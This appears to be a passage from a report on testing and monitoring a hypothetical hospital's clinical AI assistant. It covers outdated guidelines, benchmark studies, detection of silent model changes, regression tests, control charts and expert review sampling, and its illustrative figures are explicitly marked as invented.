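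Retrieving current recommendations from a small document store made every model tested more likely to endorse current advice, but it made two small models less likely to reject outdated versions. When Llama-3-8B endorsed at least one recommendation in a pair of current and outdated versions, it endorsed both 45% of the time without retrieval and 70% with it. Combining retrieval with extra training cut this to 26%. The team had trained the model on the same 195 recommendations until it got every one right, so a deployer would probably have to repeat the training after each revision.

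TempoMed-Bench tests models on real guideline revisions. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) matched successive editions of guidelines in a public archive and had a model turn 721 differences into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current advice, the superseded advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the superseded advice 15.1%, about five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined (2.9%). This pattern is much more direct evidence of outdated knowledge than failing to reject an invented recommendation.

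Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date a model's training text ended (its cutoff). Guan, Jin and colleagues suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training text because fewer documents have cited it. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model has learned every guideline published before its cutoff. The lack of a sharp drop also doesn't show that a model has information about later guidelines, because the correct advice was among the options and the model might have picked it based on earlier trials.

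The models were much worse at recalling what an earlier edition had recommended, with only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current advice. The team also asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers switched at the right year for fewer than 4% of the guideline pairs. A hospital judging whether advice given in 2019 was correct at the time should give the reviewer the 2019 guideline rather than rely on a model's memory.

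One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure the team examined, the search found the right guideline but also returned other documents that may have conflicted with it.

A tester can write an invented revision the day a guideline appears, make sure it conflicts with the guideline, and know that no model saw it in training. But an invented revision may describe advice that no doctor ever followed. A model that accepts such advice has missed a wrong detail, which is a different fault from repeating what it learned from thousands of older documents. The hospital group should use real revisions to measure whether its assistant is out of date, and invented ones only for guidelines that have no earlier edition.

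### When the model has the new text

Siepmann and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, giving the model the new guideline. In April 2024, a few days after the WHO published its revised hepatitis B guideline, they put their five cases to GPT-4, first without the guideline and then with the whole document attached. Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the new guideline, and agreement rose from 51% to 91%.

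The improvement is large, as one would expect when the training text ended before the guideline appeared. But the percentages correspond to 18 and 32 of 35 verdicts on only five answers in each condition, and the physicians often disagreed about the same answer. GPT-4 also answered first without the guideline and then with it in the same chat, so part of the gain could come from having a second try. The study supports giving the model the new text, but it doesn't reliably show how much this helps on other questions.

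ChronoEvo tested the same remedy on a much larger scale, and the best of its 14 models fully applied only 77.9% of the revisions it was shown. The study's main model, the small Qwen3-4B, did worse. When a new recommendation replaced an old one, it recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but applied it in full in only 41.1%. Its answers kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation changed, compared with 3.0% for additions. Longer new recommendations were also harder to apply in full. The hospital group should therefore check most carefully the answers where the new edition replaces earlier advice or changes how strongly it recommends something.

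Answers that only partly apply a revised guideline are often clinically incorrect. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, found that 144 had not fully applied the revision, and judged 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect. If the hospital's assistant performed like GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, it would apply the revision incompletely in about 11 of the 48 affected scenarios and give clinically incorrect advice in about four, even when given the new text.

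Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. It had no clear effect on how often the model applied a revision in full. The instruction is easy to add, so the hospital group may as well include it, but the group will still need to test again.

These rates may not match those of a deployed assistant. Zeng and colleagues showed the models the old recommendation alongside the new evidence, which could lead them to mix the two. A hospital that removes the old text might get better results. On the other hand, GPT-5 graded the answers and was more lenient than the clinicians. Of the 300 answers that both graded, GPT-5 found full application in 57.3% and the clinicians found it in 52.0%. The three highest-scoring models came from the same developer as GPT-5.

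Most of the models in these four studies are now old:

| Study | Revisions | Best-known or strongest model tested | Access to the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siepmann and colleagues | 5 real | GPT-4 | In half of the tests |
| DriftMedQA | 195 invented | GPT-4o | In the retrieval tests |
| TempoMed-Bench | 721 real | GPT-5 | Only through search tools |
| ChronoEvo | 1,709 real | GPT-5.6 Sol | In the main test |

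Only the ChronoEvo scores are close to current, and even GPT-5.6 Sol has successors. The older percentages are a poor guide to how a model released this autumn would perform. The types of failure will probably persist longer than the scores, particularly the gap between noticing a revision and fully applying it, which appeared in every model in ChronoEvo.

### Whether models can maintain the key themselves

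If a model can list the differences between two guidelines, the group might consider letting it update the key without experts. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested models on the more ambitious task of proposing what a guideline update should change. In August 2025 they gave two models with web search the 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, from Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the German-speaking cancer and blood societies. Human experts had been revising the guideline confidentially since February 2024 and did not publish the new version until October 2025, so the models could not copy it.

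The published revision contained 30 substantive changes. OpenAI's o4-mini-high predicted 40% of them and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 36.7%, counting each partial match as half. Both did fairly well on new drugs and disease classifications, but neither predicted any of the four changes to radiotherapy.

In their wrong predictions, the models typically presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard in Germany, and treated promising results as settled practice where the committee kept several options open. About a fifth of their citations were news reports, and OpenAI's model also invented 12 studies. An answer key based on such predictions would overstate certainty and include advice meant for other countries, and an assistant would then score well for making the same mistakes.

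However, the 40% figure doesn't measure how well a model could update the hospital's key, because the models had to predict what a committee would decide, whereas the hospital has the published decision. Some of the models' proposed changes may also have been reasonable ones that the committee overlooked. The result is a good reason not to let a model rewrite entries before the guideline changes, or decide from a web search what the current standard is.

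The same study found that models did well on narrower tasks. o4-mini-high with web search was 99.2% accurate when given the names of 80 cancer trials and asked for facts such as the number of patients and the main result. In another test, Gemini searched 28 recently updated guidelines for errors, and o4-mini-high checked its findings. This process found a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline and some errors of substance, including a faulty formula for a leukaemia risk score that could have led a doctor to treat a high-risk patient as low-risk.

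Each check cost less than 50 cents, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the findings. Knauer and colleagues did not have experts independently search the same guidelines for errors, so nobody knows how many the models missed. If such a check finds no errors, that is therefore weak evidence that the document has none.

The best arrangement for the hospital group is probably to have a model compare the two editions, suggest which entries are affected and draft replacements, while experts approve every change. A second model can then check for arithmetic errors and for entries that contradict each other. Experts should also read the revised guideline's summary of changes themselves, in case the first model missed any.

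### Overruled cases

Legal answer keys go out of date in much the same way. An overruled case stays in the databases under the same citation, so a system can quote it accurately and still be wrong about the law. Citators, which flag such cases, give lawyers some of the help that the hospital's list of sources gives its staff.

Finding the affected entries can be harder in law than in medicine. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but it left standing earlier rulings that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. An answer that applies the *Chevron* test to a new regulation is now wrong, but one that relies on a 2005 ruling upholding a particular regulation may still be right. A search for entries that cite *Chevron* would find both, and a lawyer would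 have to separate them.

A legal entry also needs the date of the events in the scenario. US federal courts normally apply a new ruling to civil cases that are still open, but presume that a new statute covers only later events unless Congress clearly says otherwise. An old rule can therefore remain the correct answer for years after it is replaced. In a medical scenario, the patient usually needs the current advice, regardless of when the illness began.

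Two US federal appeals courts can also disagree on the same legal question, and each court's answer binds the lower federal courts in its region until the Supreme Court settles the matter. The answer key can include a separate entry for each region. A developer that used one answer for the whole country would mark answers wrong that are correct in one of the regions.

### When medical authorities disagree

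Medicine has no court to settle which of two conflicting guidelines is right. The best-known current dispute is over childhood vaccines in the United States. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some are writing their own guidance.

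One disputed item is the hepatitis B vaccine dose given at birth. Federal vaccine advisers changed their recommendation on it, while CIDRAP's *Study findings support the hepatitis B vaccine birth dose over other strategies* reports research that favours keeping the dose. Masters (2026), in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, reports that vaccination at birth began to fall in mid-2023, more than two years before the advisers' decision. Parents were probably asking more questions about refusing the dose well before the official advice changed, so an answer key updated only after the revision could have had too few scenarios on the subject.

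The White House, for example, settles such disputes by accepting only official sources in America.gov, the chatbot it launched on 29 September 2026. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that it offers "simple answers only from official government sources" and that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. A day after the launch, Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that she had asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and that it got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the CDC.

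Limiting the sources makes an answer easier to check, but it doesn't make the sources correct. If a chatbot repeated the CDC's changed page on autism, its answer would match the source but contradict the large studies that found no link with vaccines. A tester should therefore give two marks, one for whether the answer agrees with the cited page and one for whether it agrees with the best authority. With a single mark, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had misread a good source or accurately repeated a bad one.

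America.gov also changed so quickly that the results of a single test were soon out of date. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including that he won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions while still rejecting other false claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 September some users got answers to such questions and others got refusals. A change may have reached some users before others, or the answers may have varied between runs, as they ordinarily do. Testers of a public chatbot should record the time of each question and ask it more than once.

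The hospital group could handle disputed advice in three ways:

| Option | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Name one authority | Everyone knows in advance what counts as correct, and graders can check it easily | The key follows that authority even if it changes its advice without good evidence |
| Keep a key for each authority | The scores reveal whose advice the assistant follows | They don't tell the assistant which advice to give, and experts have more entries to maintain |
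| Require the answer to report the dispute | The clinician learns that another respected body disagrees | Answers get longer, and can make a weak position look as well supported as a strong one |

A single authority works well where law or hospital policy already determines which guidance applies. A local antibiotic protocol can reasonably take precedence over a national guideline if it reflects which bacteria are resistant in that hospital. Separate keys for each authority are more useful for a developer that sells to many hospitals, or for a researcher who wants to know what a model does by default. If a model scored 95% against a paediatric society's schedule and 60% against the CDC's, a hospital considering the model could see that it follows the society's schedule more closely.

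When two respected bodies recommend different actions to a clinician, the answer should report the dispute, as with disagreements between experts. It should also state how strong the evidence is on each side, to avoid false balance. The group needs to decide in advance which bodies count, or an assistant with web search could treat any website as one side of a medical debate.

A combination would probably suit the hospital group best. It would name a default authority for each subject, and require the assistant to mention a conflicting recommendation from any other body on its list. The invented assistant doesn't advise on children, but if the group extended it to the maternity wards, the entry on the hepatitis B birth dose might require an answer to:

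- give the hospital's own policy first
- state what the federal advisers and the paediatric society recommend, with the date of each recommendation
- describe the evidence for the birth dose, without implying that the two positions have equal support if they don't
- ask for the mother's hepatitis B test result if the question leaves it out

A committee of clinicians should choose the default authorities and publish its reasons, since the team that builds the assistant benefits from whichever choice gives the higher score. If the committee replaces an authority, staff should set a starting date, write new entries and test again, as they would for a guideline revision.

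## Watching the system in use

After release, the hospital group needs to run regression tests and review live samples regularly. A regression test reruns the 400 scenarios and compares each answer with the previous one. It can reveal a change in the system within hours, but only on questions already in the reference set. For the live sample, experts review some of the 50,000 answers that clinicians receive each month. The sample can include any question clinicians ask, but it takes longer to reveal a change.

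### Comparing two runs item by item

Suppose the developer updates the model and the assistant's score falls from 368 to 360. As before, all the hospital group's figures are invented.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 348 | 20 | 368 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The usual significance test uses only the 32 answers whose marks changed. If the update made no difference to accuracy overall, each of these marks was equally likely to have risen or fallen. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would then occur about 22% of the time (p = 0.22), so the drop is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That would require a split of at least 23 to 9.

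Experts should still read and judge the 20 new errors one by one. Some of them probably have nothing to do with the update. In the example used earlier, 36 scenarios came out right only half the time, so two runs of an unchanged assistant would differ on about 18 scenarios. Staff should therefore run each of the 20 scenarios several more times with both versions. They might find:

| Finding | New errors | What to do |
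|---|---|---|
| The old version also gets the scenario wrong in some runs | 9 | Record the scenario as unstable |
| The answer is acceptable and the judge model misgraded it | 2 | Correct the mark and check the rubric point |
| The new version is consistently wrong, with little potential for harm | 6 | Fix after the update |
| The new version consistently gives the wrong way to reverse an anticoagulant | 3 | Reject the update |

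The three anticoagulant errors are reason enough to reject the update, whatever the p-value.

Staff should run the test after every change they make to the model, instructions, search or document index. They should also run it weekly, because the developer can change something without telling them. Weekly runs would cost about $1,000 a year, at the earlier estimate of $20 for a run graded by a judge model. The test should use the same connection to the assistant that clinicians use, or it may miss faults that affect only clinicians.

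### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that updates can change a model's answers comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI openly offered these as separate versions, so the study measured the effect of updates and not of secret changes. Some of its results for GPT-4 were:

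| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, points out that every number in the original maths test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a large loss of ability. The critique also objects to the code test, which failed the June version for adding formatting marks around its code.

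The table reports Chen and colleagues' revised study, which added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop. The critique had also tried composites, but only ones with no factor below 30. Nearly all of the revised study's composites would have had a factor below 30, which probably made them easier for the March version to recognise as composite. The revised study also added the table's third row, in which the June code is better. The critique's distinction between capability and behaviour is sound, but it matters less to a deployer. If an assistant stops following its instructions after an update, clinicians get worse answers, even if a different prompt would restore the good ones.

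On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 points while 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or the reverse, 8.2% of answers became wrong and 4.0% became right. In that case, a team that looked only at the total score would have missed about half of the new errors. Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers to an opinion survey varied by chance. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the questions after the update, compared with 2.8% when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice.

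### Measuring unannounced changes

Running a full benchmark is an expensive way to find out whether a model has changed. One public project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer methods cost less because the model only has to generate a single fragment of a word.

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers. These services return the probabilities of the most likely next fragments of text along with their output. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team compared the averages of successive 24-hour periods and counted only very large shifts. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models that any company can host because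 their weights are publicly available.

Monitoring found no changes in 19 services run by OpenAI, but the observations add up to only 6.9 years, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per service per year. It did detect a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. A hospital that buys a model through a cloud company should therefore monitor that company's service rather than rely on the developer's record.

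No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't show whether a change made answers worse. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service split text into fragments.

Many services don't reveal probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get round this by searching for inputs on which two next fragments are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The team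 deliberately chose cheap services, so the proportion may not hold for the expensive models a hospital is more likely to use.

Hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.52 a year for each service. The hospital group could keep them running and start a regression test whenever a check detects a change.

### Faults under an unchanged model name

An incident at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows that a model's answers can get worse while its name stays the same. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other faults overlapped with it. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes,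 and user reports helped the company find it.

A regression test would probably have missed the early stage too. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, about three of the hospital's 400 scenarios would have been affected, and the answers to those might still have been right. Individual users could fare much worse than average, because once one of their requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

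The second incident involved Claude Code, a programming tool, and left the underlying model service unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes in March and April 2026:

- The company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster.
- A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
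- A new instruction told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. A hospital could easily make the same mistake, since busy clinicians like short answers and a warning about kidney function may be the first thing cut. Staff should run all 400 scenarios after even a one-line change to the instructions. They should also resume some test conversations after a long pause, because tests that always start a new conversation would never trigger a bug like the second one.

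### Fixed versions and their retirement

Deployers can request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of using a general name such as gpt-5, which may later refer to a newer version. Fixing the version prevents planned updates from reaching clinicians before the hospital has tested them, but it doesn't prevent server faults like those at Anthropic.

A fixed version is also available only for a limited time. OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated (still usable, with an announced retirement) or shut down, and emails affected customers. *Clarification needed*, a discussion on its customer forum, lists a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for gpt-5-2025-08-07, 16 months after the date in its name, and GPT-5.5 as the replacement. A customer started the discussion by asking whether it was safe to switch from a dated version of a smaller model to its general name.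 Switching would keep the service running only if the general name remained available, and the customer would lose control over when the model changed.

Notice periods for model shutdowns vary. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists six months' notice for some image models, from 2 June to 1 December 2026. *Deprecation notice*, which quotes an email to customers, announces shutdowns over three to six months, with the first group in July 2026.

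A forced replacement calls for the same shortened trial as any other change of model. The hospital group can run both versions side by side only during the notice period. In that time, staff should run every scenario several times on the old version and store the answers, so that they can later tell whether an error is new or one the old version sometimes made too.

### Logging answers and choosing a sample

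The live sample depends on a good log. For each answer, the group should record:

- the question, the full answer and the time
- the user's role and site
- the exact version of the model, the instructions and the settings
- the passages that the search supplied, with their document versions
- what the clinician did next, such as rephrasing the question or reporting the answer

If staff later find that an old protocol was in the index for three days, they can use the log to identify the affected answers and warn the clinicians who received them.

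The log will contain patient information, so the group should decide before release who may read it and for what purpose. Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could look at users' conversations, which protected users but slowed the 2025 investigation.

Reviewers can choose answers at random or because something about them looks suspicious. Suppose 3% of the assistant's answers, or 1,500 a month, are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about six errors. A second set of 200, chosen because a clinician complained, the search found nothing or the subject was dangerous, might contain 40. The second set is much better for finding errors to fix, but it can't show how common errors are, and neither can test scenarios written to provoke errors.

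The group can still review more answers on dangerous subjects if it weights the results, as it did for the test scenarios. If such subjects make up 5% of questions, and random samples show errors in 8% of those answers and 2% of the rest, the overall error rate is 2.3%.

User feedback should lead to a review, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of accuracy, partly because clinicians can't report errors they don't notice. Anthropic also could not at first distinguish the reports in either incident from normal variation in feedback.

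Some warning signs are visible without expert review. Guan and colleagues distinguish monitoring that requires known correct answers from monitoring that only checks whether the model's outputs have changed. Across all 50,000 answers, the hospital group could track the average length, the share that are refusals and the share without a citation. A sudden change in any of these should prompt a regression test, though accuracy can fall while all of them stay the same.

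### The case for formal tests

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring should consist of statistical tests with known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In their view, existing checks are often manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a decline in performance.

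They propose testing first whether the patients or other inputs have changed, and then whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ:

performance before release − performance now > τ

A second version tests whether current performance is below a fixed minimum. If performance has fallen, the next step is to find out which groups of patients are affected.

Dolin and colleagues limit their argument to predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, and exclude language models. The performance test is easy to apply to language models because it only requires marking each answer right or wrong, but testing whether free-text questions have changed is harder.

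A formal test can also give false reassurance. Even if the hospital tolerated no decline (τ = 0), comparing 200 answers from before release with 200 current ones would detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5% only about a quarter of the time. A hospital that reports "no significant decline" should also report how large a decline its test could have detected.

### Control charts

A control chart plots the error rate each month and triggers an alarm when it crosses a limit. The usual limit is three standard errors above the normal rate. With 200 answers reviewed each month and a normal error rate of 3%:

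limit = 3% + 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200) = 6.6%

The chart therefore triggers an alarm only when at least 14 of 200 answers are wrong. If the true error rate stayed at 3%, that would happen by chance about once in 27 years. If the true rate rose to 5%, clinicians would receive 1,000 more wrong answers a month, but the chart would trigger an alarm in only about one month in eight.

The chart is slow because it considers each month separately. A cumulative-sum chart carries evidence forward. Each month, staff add the number of errors to a running total and subtract a number between the expected counts at the normal rate (6) and the unacceptable rate (10). If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. With 8 subtracted each month and an alarm at a total of 8, six months might look like this:

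| Month | Errors in 200 answers | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | +1 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | +4 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | +2 | 9 (alarm) |

No single month comes close to 14 errors, so the ordinary chart would have stayed silent. Over the long run, the two kinds of chart compare as follows:

| Alarm rule | Average wait after a rise to 5% | Average time between false alarms at 3% |
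|---|---|---|
| 14 or more errors in one month | 7.7 months | About 27 years |
| Running total of 8 or more | 4.5 months | About 30 years |
| Running total of 5 or more | 3.0 months | About 6 years |

The third rule is probably best for the hospital group. A false alarm every six years would take a few days to investigate, but finding the problem almost five months earlier would prevent nearly 5,000 wrong answers.

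Both charts depend on knowing the normal error rate. If the true rate is 3%, a month's sample of 200 answers could easily contain anywhere from 2 to 11 errors, so the group should set the baseline from several months of reviews. It should also mix some old answers into each month's batch without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers fail answers they used to pass, the difference comes from a change in their standard rather than in the assistant.

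### Combining a judge model with expert reviews

At one cent per answer, a judge model could grade all 50,000 answers for about $500 a month. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) recommend this as the first of two tiers. In the second, people review the answers that the judge flags.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of wrong answers and passes 95% of correct ones, as in the earlier example. If 1,500 answers are wrong, it flags 1,200 of them along with 2,425 correct answers. Reviewers would need about 360 hours to read all 3,625 at six minutes each, and they would still miss the 300 wrong answers that the judge passed.

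A better plan is to have experts review a random sample from each group, say 60 flagged answers and 140 passed ones. If they find 20 errors among the flagged answers and one among the passed answers:

error rate = 7.25% × 20/60 + 92.75% × 1/140 = 3.1%

These 200 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 490 reviews of randomly chosen answers would. Because experts check both groups every month, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased if the judge gets worse. The correction formula used for test scores, by contrast, assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. After a rise to 5%, an ordinary control chart based on this estimate would trigger an alarm in about one month in three instead of one in eight, but it would also produce about twice as many false alarms.

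The estimate is very sensitive to errors among the passed answers. One more error among those 140 would raise it from 3.1% to 3.7%, so two experts should check every error found there.

### Pooling results across tools

Hospitals often use one language model for several jobs. Kellogg and colleagues propose organising monitoring by capability, such as summarising or answering questions, rather than by task. They argue that a conventional model trained on one hospital's patients will inevitably get worse as those patients change, but that a language model may not, because it wasn't trained for a particular task or population. Its failures are more likely to come from something several tasks share.

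In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model in three tools, which summarise hospital stays, draft notes from appointments and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern in that tool alone. When staff combine reports of omissions from all three, they find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and they fix all three tools by shortening the input.

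Combining results from several tools can make a rise in errors much easier to detect. If three tools each have 200 answers reviewed a month and all three go from 3% to 5% errors, an ordinary chart of the combined 600 answers would trigger an alarm in almost half of all months, compared with one in eight for each separate chart. But if only one tool gets worse, the combined chart would trigger an alarm in only about 4% of months, because the overall error rate rises much less. The hospital group should therefore keep a chart for each tool as well as a combined one. Kellogg and colleagues expect that some very high-risk uses will still need individual monitoring.

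More charts also mean more false alarms. With 50 unrelated charts, each with a 0.3% chance of a false alarm a month, about 14% of months would have at least one. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that control false alarms across many monitors.

### After an alarm

Kellogg and colleagues stress that detecting a decline is useless unless someone is responsible for finding the cause and restoring performance. The hospital group should name that person before releasing the assistant. If severe errors trigger the alarm, staff should switch off the assistant or restore the previous version before investigating.

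The next step is to have a second expert confirm the errors, and then to run the regression test. Together with the live errors, its result points to the likely cause:

| Regression test | Live errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | On many subjects | A new model version, a server fault or edited instructions |
| Worse | Mostly on one subject | A missing or outdated document in the index |
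| Unchanged | Mostly from new users or on new subjects | A change in the questions |
| Unchanged | Answers that match superseded advice | A guideline revision that has not reached the answer key or the index |
| Unchanged | Similar to answers that reviewers used to pass | Stricter reviewers |

Many problems can be fixed without a new model. Changing the instructions or replacing a document may be enough, and if clinicians misread a correct answer, the group may need to change the screen or how it trains them. Once the problem is solved, staff should contact clinicians who received seriously wrong answers, add versions of those questions to the reference set and reset the running total.

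The hospital also has to be able to work without the assistant. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on a model may lose skills, which makes a faulty model harder to switch off. They recommend that professionals regularly carry out important tasks without AI.

### Monitoring at Vanderbilt and Stanford

Hospitals have begun to build such programmes. Vanderbilt's is called the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS), and Kellogg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on its design. The word "algorithmovigilance" is modelled on "pharmacovigilance", the practice of watching for harm from drugs already on the market.

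Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, described how it monitors its language models in a 2025 talk. More than 4,000 clinicians there had used ChatEHR, which answers questions about a patient's record. Stanford checks the same three things for its language models as for its other models: whether the system runs reliably, whether its output is accurate and whether it improves care. Keyes said accuracy was the hardest to define and monitor, and that nobody had definitively solved the problem.

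One of Stanford's tools suggests which patients might benefit from seeing a specialist and cites evidence from the record. A clinician accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the data team tracks the share rejected. A rise suggests a problem, such as a change in how staff write notes. Clinicians make these decisions anyway, so the team gets expert judgements with almost no extra work. But clinicians see the suggestion before they decide, so a low rejection rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that they have stopped checking it.

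Stanford also keeps its own sets of test cases for important tasks and runs them when a new model comes out. When GPT-5 appeared, the team was using older models that were about to lose support, and it used these tests to decide whether to switch.

A third check automatically compares claims with each patient's notes to find any that the notes do not support. In the report for August 2025, which compared three models, GPT-4o mini made unsupported claims at a much higher rate than the other two, and the team recommended replacing it. Keyes gave no exact rates. The comparison is fair only if the checker makes similar mistakes with all three models and GPT-4o mini was not handling harder tasks.

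## What monitoring of live answers misses

### Severe errors too rare to sample

If the hospital group's assistant makes one severe error in every 10,000 answers, clinicians receive about five a month, but a random sample of 200 answers a month will include one only about once every four years. By the rule of three, the group would need to review 30,000 answers without finding a severe error to show that the rate is no higher than this. At 200 a month, that would take twelve and a half years.

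Reviewing the riskiest answers first should help if staff can tell which ones they are. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tested one way to predict this for an assistant built into the health records of an academic medical centre. They trained a simple statistical model on clinicians' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the assistant answered, the model estimated the risk of a thumbs-down from the question, the user's profession and department, and the language model in use. Over 19 weeks of new ratings, it gave a thumbs-down answer a higher risk than a thumbs-up one 72% of the time, compared with 62% when it used only the question and 50% for random guessing.

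The table below applies the 72% figure to the five severe errors. It assumes that severe errors are as predictable as rejections and that risk scores follow bell curves. It also assumes that four of the five errors concern the dangerous subjects that make up 5% of questions, and that the judge model flags 80% of severe errors. Every number except the 72% is invented.

| Answers reviewed each month | Severe errors found |
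|---|---|
| 200 at random | One in about four years |
| The 200 with the highest predicted risk | One every six months |
| 200 of the 3,625 that the judge flags | One every four or five months |
| 200 of the 2,500 on dangerous subjects | One every three months |
| All 275 on dangerous subjects that the judge flags | About three a month |

Combining the last two filters works far better than using either alone, and takes about 28 hours of reading. But it would still miss about two severe errors a month, and more if the judge tends to pass the worst ones. A rejection also doesn't reliably indicate an error, since a clinician may reject a correct answer for being too long and accept one that gives the wrong dose. The group still needs its random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

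Hospitals could also pool their reviews. Kellogg and colleagues propose that institutions share monitoring, which would require standard logs but no exchange of data or models. If 50 hospitals used the same assistant and each reviewed 200 random answers a month, together they would find about one severe error a month.

Developers can look for rare failures before users meet them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many partial answers and spend more computing time on those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Their method reads the model's internal signals, so a hospital that only rents a model usually can't use it. The hospital can still rerun its riskiest live questions many times, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines how to choose which questions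 to rerun.

### Outcomes that hide whether the answer was right

The group rarely learns what happened to the patient after an answer. Even if it did, the outcome could be misleading, because good advice changes the treatment, which changes the outcome.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) analyses this problem for models that predict a single event. In an invented example, a model raises an alert for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would deteriorate if nobody acted. Another 50 patients deteriorate without an alert. Half the alerts are right, and the model catches half of all deteriorations.

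Now suppose doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 deteriorations. The records will include only 20 deteriorations among the 100 patients with alerts, so the alerts will seem to be right 20% of the time, and the model will seem to have caught 20 of 70 deteriorations, or 29%. The model is as good as before, but a hospital that trusted these figures might switch it off. In one of the team's simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower than it was.

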